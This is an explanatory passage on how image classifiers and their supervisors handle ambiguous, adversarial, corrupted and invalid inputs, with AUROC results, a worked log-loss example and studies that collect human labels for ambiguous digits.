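Networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and AmbiGuess images ranked the two intended digits first and second for 95% of the ambiguous MNIST test images, compared with 32% for networks trained only on ordinary images. The mixed-data networks learned to identify the intended pair, but they might have done so partly from the style of the generated images. Weiss and colleagues reviewed 300 images per dataset themselves but did not collect labels from independent people. They note that one image labelled as ambiguous between 0 and 1 would look like a plain 0 to most people, because the line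 representing the 1 is barely visible.

They then tested 16 supervisors on four kinds of difficult input. The table gives AUROC values for three of them on MNIST, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The "invalid" images are pictures of clothes.

| Supervisor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the classifier's output probabilities | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
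| VAE reconstruction error | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Distance of activations from the training data | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Reconstruction error detected every picture of clothing but hardly any ambiguous images. This is partly because the training data included ambiguous images to make them in-distribution. Still, the result confirms that an image can resemble the training data and have an unclear label. A system that has to detect all four kinds of input needs more than one supervisor.

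A classifier can also assign high probability to a label when no one can recognise the image. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) heavily altered CIFAR-10 photographs while keeping a network's original answer at almost 100% confidence. A second network recognised only about 49% of the most heavily altered images, and supervisors based on confidence flagged none of them. Only five people took part in the accompanying human test.

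### What a correct answer would be

An ambiguous image has no single correct label, but some answers are still better than others. Suppose that $p(4|x) = 0.6$ and $p(9|x) = 0.4$. If the classifier has to return one label, "4" is the best choice, "9" is defensible, and "7" is an error. If it returns probabilities, it should give about 60% to 4 and 40% to 9. A tester can score this with the expected log loss,

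$$-\sum_y p(y|x)\,\log q(y|x)$$

where $q$ is the classifier's answer. The loss is lowest, at 0.67 nats, when $q$ equals $p$. A classifier that gives 99% to 4 and 1% to 9 has a loss of 1.85, although its first choice is the best one.

How a program should respond to a difficult input depends on why the input is difficult. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If an image doesn't contain enough information to decide, the program should report a probability, so the patient can decide whether to have further tests. If the image shows an implant that is new to the program, a human expert should examine it. If it isn't an ultrasound image at all, the program should give no answer.

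All of this requires a good estimate of $p(y|x)$, and the most direct way to get one is to ask many people to label $x$. Wei, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) for 19,943 digits generated by a diffusion model. They used classifiers to guide the model towards images between two digits, for example by pushing one classifier's output towards "3" and another's towards "7". After exclusions, 246 people gave 116,715 answers, and they disagreed on more than half of the images.

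An ordinary network's uncertainty on these images was almost unrelated to people's. The rank correlation between the entropy of its probabilities and the entropy of people's answers was 0.08. Training on the human answers raised the correlation to 0.74, so classifiers can learn to be less certain about images that people disagree on.

The labels are still rough, because each image received only about six answers and people had to choose a digit even if they saw none. One careless answer out of six makes a clear 3 look 17% ambiguous. These data can show whether a classifier's uncertainty is right on average, but judging its answer to a particular image requires labels from more people.
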